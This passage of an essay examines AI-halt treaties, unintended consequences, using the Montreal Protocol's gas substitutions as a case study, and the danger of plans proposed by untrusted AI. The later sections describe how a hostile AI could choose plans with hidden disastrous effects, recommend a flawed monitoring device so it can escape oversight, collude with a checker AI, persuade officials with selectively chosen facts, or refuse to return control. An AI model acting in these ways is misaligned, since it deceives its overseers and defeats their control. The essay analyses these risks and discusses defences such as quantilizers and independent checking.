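Officials had a milder version of this problem in 2022, when they based the chip rules on connection speed and Nvidia changed the connection. In both cases the purpose of the rule is easy to understand, but it takes specialists to find a number that tracks it, and nobody has found one that reliably tracks danger. Yudkowsky remarked of Pachocki's graph that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. If he is right, people can agree on a limit and obey it perfectly without knowing whether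 it is low enough.

### What governments have done

The companies' proposals would be much stronger if the American and Chinese governments enforced them. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six American technology companies signed an accord on superintelligence at the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, but the accord is voluntary.

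Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, made some progress on AI at a summit. Within days, by the beginning of October, Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). A halt of the kind Scher and colleagues describe would need much closer cooperation, because the two governments would have to let each other's inspectors into their most valuable data centres.

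### Political will or stronger technology

Scher and colleagues think the main thing missing is political will, and there is some reason to think it could grow. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A year later, the heads of the two leading AI companies were asking for limits on their own products. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol before the science was settled and strengthened it as the evidence improved. If humanity survived it, a frightening AI accident might change more minds than any argument.

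The opposite view is that no agreement could stay stable without stronger technology than people now have. Yudkowsky's points 6 and 7 from 2022 rely on a similar view, and the arithmetic of the cap partly supports it. As long as algorithms kept improving, an AI treaty would face the kind of pressure a nuclear treaty would face if bombs each year needed only a third as much uranium as the year before. Each government would also suspect the others of secretly improving their algorithms. Even a sincere coalition might find after ten years that it had to choose between searching private homes and giving up.

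"Stronger technology" could include verification equipment that a treaty lacks, such as tamper-proof chips that report their activity, or better ways of telling whether an official is lying. An AI might help invent this equipment, which would be new but would have most of the features that make engineering possible to check. Engineers could spend months attacking a prototype in a laboratory, and rival governments could each take one apart. Governments could also deploy it openly and in stages, because the people it monitored would have agreed to it.

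The harder case is a technology that ends the danger without anyone's consent, or an aligned superintelligence that makes the treaty unnecessary. Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting plans that humans can't understand apply to both. Whether people would ever need either depends heavily on how fast algorithms would improve under a serious research ban, which no government has tried.

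## How a plan that is easy to follow can still hide something

A treaty to halt AI development is a plan that people can understand from beginning to end. Defenders of Yudkowsky's argument still have a good reply, which is that people can understand how a plan works without knowing everything it will do. Yudkowsky relies on this distinction in point 29 of *AGI Ruin*, which is about judging an AI's output by inspection.

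A simple plan could have hidden consequences because the world is complicated, or because the planner knew of a bad effect and chose the plan for that reason. People might also understand a plan but not how an AI got them to agree to it.

### Why people miss consequences

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the sociologist Robert Merton gave five reasons why actions have consequences that people don't foresee. Sometimes people are ignorant, often because finding out more would take longer than they have. Sometimes they make a mistake, such as assuming that what worked last time will work again. They may want the immediate result so badly that they don't look any further, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". Or they may act out of duty and not consider the results at all. Finally, a public prediction can change the behavior it describes.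 Merton thought Marx's forecast of growing misery among workers had encouraged them to form unions, which then slowed the process Marx had predicted.

Only ignorance matches Yudkowsky's description of people who lack the facts. In the other cases, people could have foreseen the consequence if they had looked for it or thought more carefully.

In *System Effects* (1997), the political scientist Robert Jervis explains why a plan's effects are hard to foresee. He calls something a system if its parts are so connected that a change in one changes others, and if the whole behaves differently from the parts. Monteiro's *We Can Never Study Merely One Thing* (2012) sums up the book as "we can never do merely one thing." For example, tighter airport security might lead to more deaths if the delays make some travelers drive instead, since driving is more dangerous than flying.

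People in a system also react to theories about it. During the Cold War, many American leaders believed that one concession would make the United States look weak and invite further challenges. A leader who believes this will show firmness after each concession, which may prevent the challenges and make the theory look false. An AI's forecast of how governments would respond to a plan could go wrong in the same way if the governments read the forecast.

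### What replaced CFCs

Once governments had decided to phase out CFCs, manufacturers needed other gases for refrigerators and foam. They turned first to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone. Governments then began phasing those out too, and manufacturers moved on to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine but trap heat. Over a century, a kilogram of the common refrigerant HFC-134a warms the climate about 1,470 times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide, according to NOAA's *How has the protection of climate by the Montreal Protocol expanded beyond ...?*

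Scientists knew about this early on. Fisher, Hales and colleagues, in *Relative Effects on Global Warming of Halogenated Methanes and Ethanes*, calculated the warming effect of HFC-134a and other substitutes for a 1989 scientific assessment. Fisher and Hales worked for Du Pont, a leading manufacturer of CFCs. Zimmer (1995) called HCFCs and HFCs "formidable greenhouse gases" in the popular science magazine Discover. Governments did not agree to control HFCs until October 2016, at a meeting in Kigali, Rwanda.

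In Merton's terms, the trouble was less ignorance than immediacy of interest, because governments urgently wanted to save the ozone layer and HFCs helped them do it. The choice was also defensible, since CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases themselves. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), a fact sheet from an institute that campaigns for the treaty, cites a study in Nature finding that the Montreal Protocol will avoid about 2.5°C of warming by 2100. About 1.7°C of this comes from keeping CFCs out of the air. Most of the rest comes from protecting plants, which would have absorbed less carbon dioxide if stronger ultraviolet light had damaged them. Merton also noted that unanticipated consequences can be good, and researchers first quantified this benefit to plants in 2021.

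The Kigali Amendment took seven years to negotiate. HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15% a year in 2016, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). At that rate, it would roughly double or more in seven years. Most developing countries must eventually cut their use by 80%, and other countries by 85%, with deadlines between 2036 and 2047. World HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell the next year. By November 2026, 176 of the Montreal Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). NOAA expects HFCs to warm the world by about 0.06°C by 2100 if everyone complies, compared with 0.3 to 0.5°C without controls.

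Manufacturers are switching to yet another group of gases, hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs). One of them, HFO-1234yf, lasts only 12 days in the air and warms the climate less than the same weight of carbon dioxide. But many CFC substitutes, including some HFOs, break down into trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), which persists in the environment for a very long time. According to Lancaster University's *CFC replacements behind hundreds of thousands of tonnes of global ‘forever chemical’ pollution*, CFC replacements and anaesthetics deposited about 335,500 tonnes of TFA on the Earth's surface between 2000 and 2022. The yearly amount could peak at any time between 2025 and 2100. Concentrations in rain and seawater are generally far below toxic levels, so the pollution may turn out to be harmless, but researchers are still studying it.

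Over its lifetime, a cooling system often causes more emissions through the electricity it uses than through leaks. The Ozone Secretariat therefore warns that a badly managed switch to the new gases could increase emissions from power stations even as HFC emissions fall.

### When people can watch and stop

Every step of this story was easy to follow, and each substitute brought a new side effect. Governments coped because they could monitor the air, change the rules and replace the gases gradually. These remedies work if people can notice a harm and respond before it grows too large. HFC use grew by 10 to 15% a year, doubling every five to seven years, so even slow diplomacy could catch up. If self-copying machines doubled every hour, their number would grow almost 17 million-fold during a day's delay.

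People can also stop an action without being able to undo its effects. HFC-23, which factories release mainly as a by-product of making other gases, stays in the air for about 228 years. If all emissions ended tomorrow, most of the gas would still be there in a hundred years. The amount in the atmosphere rose by 44% between 2009 and 2019, and governments still can't fully account for its sources.

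Trying a plan on a small scale also has limits. Monteiro points out that a controlled experiment changes one thing and holds the rest fixed, which removes the kind of effect Jervis was writing about. A trial of HFCs in a thousand refrigerators would have shown that they kept food cold, but not how they affected the climate, which scientists had to calculate. A trial can also make a plan look worse than it is. If one country halted AI development as an experiment, its researchers might move abroad to keep working, which they couldn't do if every country halted it.

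A worldwide halt could have side effects. Suppose it collapsed after ten years in which researchers had secretly improved their algorithms and factories had made plenty of chips for other uses. Developers might then build in months what would otherwise have taken years, leaving everyone less time to react. People can foresee this problem and plan for it, for example by limiting the number of chips, but there may be others that nobody has thought of.

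Still, governments could monitor a treaty or an embargo, introduce it in stages and amend it. They would have less chance to correct a deterrent threat, since the first clear sign of failure may be a war. Nobody could recall GPU-hunting machines after releasing them, unless the machines had an off switch that worked everywhere. If people handed control to a superintelligence they wrongly believed to be aligned, it could refuse to give control back.

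This supports Yudkowsky's point 29, because nobody can foresee every consequence of a large act, however simple. But the difficulty applies equally to plans that humans make, including the Montreal Protocol and Yudkowsky's own proposal for a halt, and to letting AI companies carry on. It is a reason to prefer acts that people can correct, whoever proposed them, but it doesn't show that people can never check a powerful act well enough to go ahead.

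### A planner that chooses the bad plan

Suppose that one of the chemists who developed HFCs had been trying to warm the planet, and that the person checking their work asked only whether a new gas contained chlorine or bromine. HFO-1234yf, HFC-134a and HFC-23 would all have passed. HFO-1234yf warms the climate less than the same weight of carbon dioxide, while HFC-134a warms it 1,470 times as much and HFC-23 14,700 times as much. A hostile chemist who knew these figures could have recommended HFC-23 as briefly and clearly as either of the others.

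The danger grows with the number of plans that a checker can't tell apart. Suppose 1,000 plans look equally good, and each has a 0.1% chance of a hidden disastrous effect. If people pick one at random, the chance of disaster is 0.1%. But a hostile planner that can see the hidden effects will recommend a disastrous plan if there is at least one among the 1,000. If the chances are independent, the probability of that is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

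| Plans that look equally good | Chance that a hostile planner finds a disastrous one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% |

An AI could hide something even in a treaty that is easy to follow. Suppose governments ask it which company should make the tamper-proof devices that monitor their chips, and several companies' devices pass every test. If one company's device has a flaw that only the AI has noticed, the AI can recommend that company in a single sentence and later use the flaw to escape monitoring. A simple plan leaves fewer places to hide something, but simplicity protects people much less when they can't trust the planner.

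The figures are illustrative, since nobody knows how many plans would pass a real check or how often such plans hide a disaster. If each plan had a one-in-a-million chance of hiding one, a hostile planner choosing among 1,000 would find such a plan only about 0.1% of the time. Many harmful effects would also take years to appear, and people could interrupt some of them. But an AI might be able to invent a harmful plan that looks good, not just choose from existing ones, in which case the calculation would understate the danger.

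### Giving the planner less to choose

People can reduce the danger by asking narrower questions. If an AI may only answer yes or no to a proposal, and each answer has a 0.1% chance of leading to disaster, a hostile AI can find a disastrous answer about 0.2% of the time. However, people then have to come up with the proposal themselves.

Better checking also helps a lot. If checkers caught 99% of the disastrous plans, each plan that passed would have about a 0.001% chance of disaster, and a hostile planner choosing among 1,000 of them would succeed about 1% of the time.

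Another method is to take the final choice away from the planner. On average, one of the original 1,000 plans is disastrous. If the planner must list 100 of them and people pick one at random, the chance of disaster is about 1%, even if the planner lists every disastrous plan it knows of. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, worked out a general version of this idea in *Quantilizers* (2016). If an AI picks at random from the best tenth of some ordinary set of actions, a disaster is at most ten times as likely as if it picked at random from the whole set. The listed plans must differ in substance, though, because a hostile planner could write the same bad plan in a hundred ways.

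People could also ask a second AI to look for hidden effects. If it catches 90% of disastrous plans, and the first AI can't tell which ones it will miss, the chance of disaster falls from 63% to about 6%. If the first AI can predict the misses, the chance falls to 9.5%. As with KataGo's check of AlphaGo, the second AI helps less if it shares the first one's blind spots, and it doesn't help at all if the two are working together, so a copy of the first AI would be a poor choice.

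When people draw up a plan without an AI, they avoid the risk that a hostile AI chose it, although one of them could be hostile too. For example, MIRI's governance researchers wrote their treaty for halting AI development themselves, and others can examine their reasons and interests in the usual ways. An AI could still influence a plan written by people if they let it set the thresholds, design the monitoring devices or decide which objections to mention.

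This is the best support for the original claim, because it shows that an untrusted AI's plan can be dangerous even if people understand every step. But the danger comes from the planner's intentions and superior knowledge, so a plan doesn't have to be powerful to be dangerous in this way. An untrusted AI could hide something just as easily in a routine software update.

### When nobody understands the persuasion

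Everyone could understand a treaty to halt AI development, but they might not understand why a reluctant president agreed to it after talking to an AI.

AI has changed people's opinions in controlled experiments. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans who each believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with a model that argued against it. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker reviewed a sample of 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

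AI has usually changed people's views less on political candidates. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots before the 2024 American presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the effects were about 10 points.

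Making a model more persuasive can make it less accurate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. They estimated that, with the most persuasive combination of methods, a conversation moved people's views by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by 26 among those who had disagreed at first. Nearly 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate. The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, which a listener could hardly check during a short chat.

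AI can also argue people out of a right answer. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet try to influence people taking a quiz for money. Those it steered toward right answers scored about 12 percentage points higher than people who answered alone, and those it steered toward wrong answers scored about 15 points lower.

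These experiments used older models, and current models may well be more persuasive. But the participants were members of the public who had little to lose by changing their minds. None tested whether an AI could get a government to give up something valuable when its officials have advisers, rivals and months to reconsider.

Giving someone true evidence differs from manipulating them, even if both change their mind. The listener can check good evidence, and it would be hard to produce if the claim were false. British scientists' measurements of the ozone hole were good evidence because other scientists could repeat them. Manipulation, such as playing on a minister's vanity or fear, works about as well for a false claim as for a true one. It tends to work less well once the person knows how the persuader chose the words.

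An AI could mislead without saying anything false. If there are 1,000 true facts about a treaty, it can mention only the 20 that favor signing. This is the same trick as choosing one plan out of 1,000, and checking each fact would not reveal it. People can guard against it by having opponents of the treaty use an equally capable AI to look for what the first AI left out.

Governments can also win consent by means that everyone understands. They drew China and India into the Montreal Protocol partly by paying for the switch away from ozone-depleting chemicals, and an AI might suggest a similar deal that nobody had thought of. Diplomats could read the terms and decide whether to accept them.

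If the necessary governments would join the treaty only if they were manipulated, the treaty and the persuasion together would form an opaque plan, and Yudkowsky's argument would apply. MIRI's list counts an AI as dangerous if it is clever enough to treat people as "manipulable machinery" and can exchange messages with them. People who used such an AI to win over reluctant presidents would have to trust it not to manipulate either them or the presidents for its own purposes. Yudkowsky also thinks an AI that only supplied good arguments would be too weak to stop the next developer. The experiments don't settle whether he is right, because they show fairly ordinary models changing some minds with facts, but only on questions where those people had little to lose by changing their minds.
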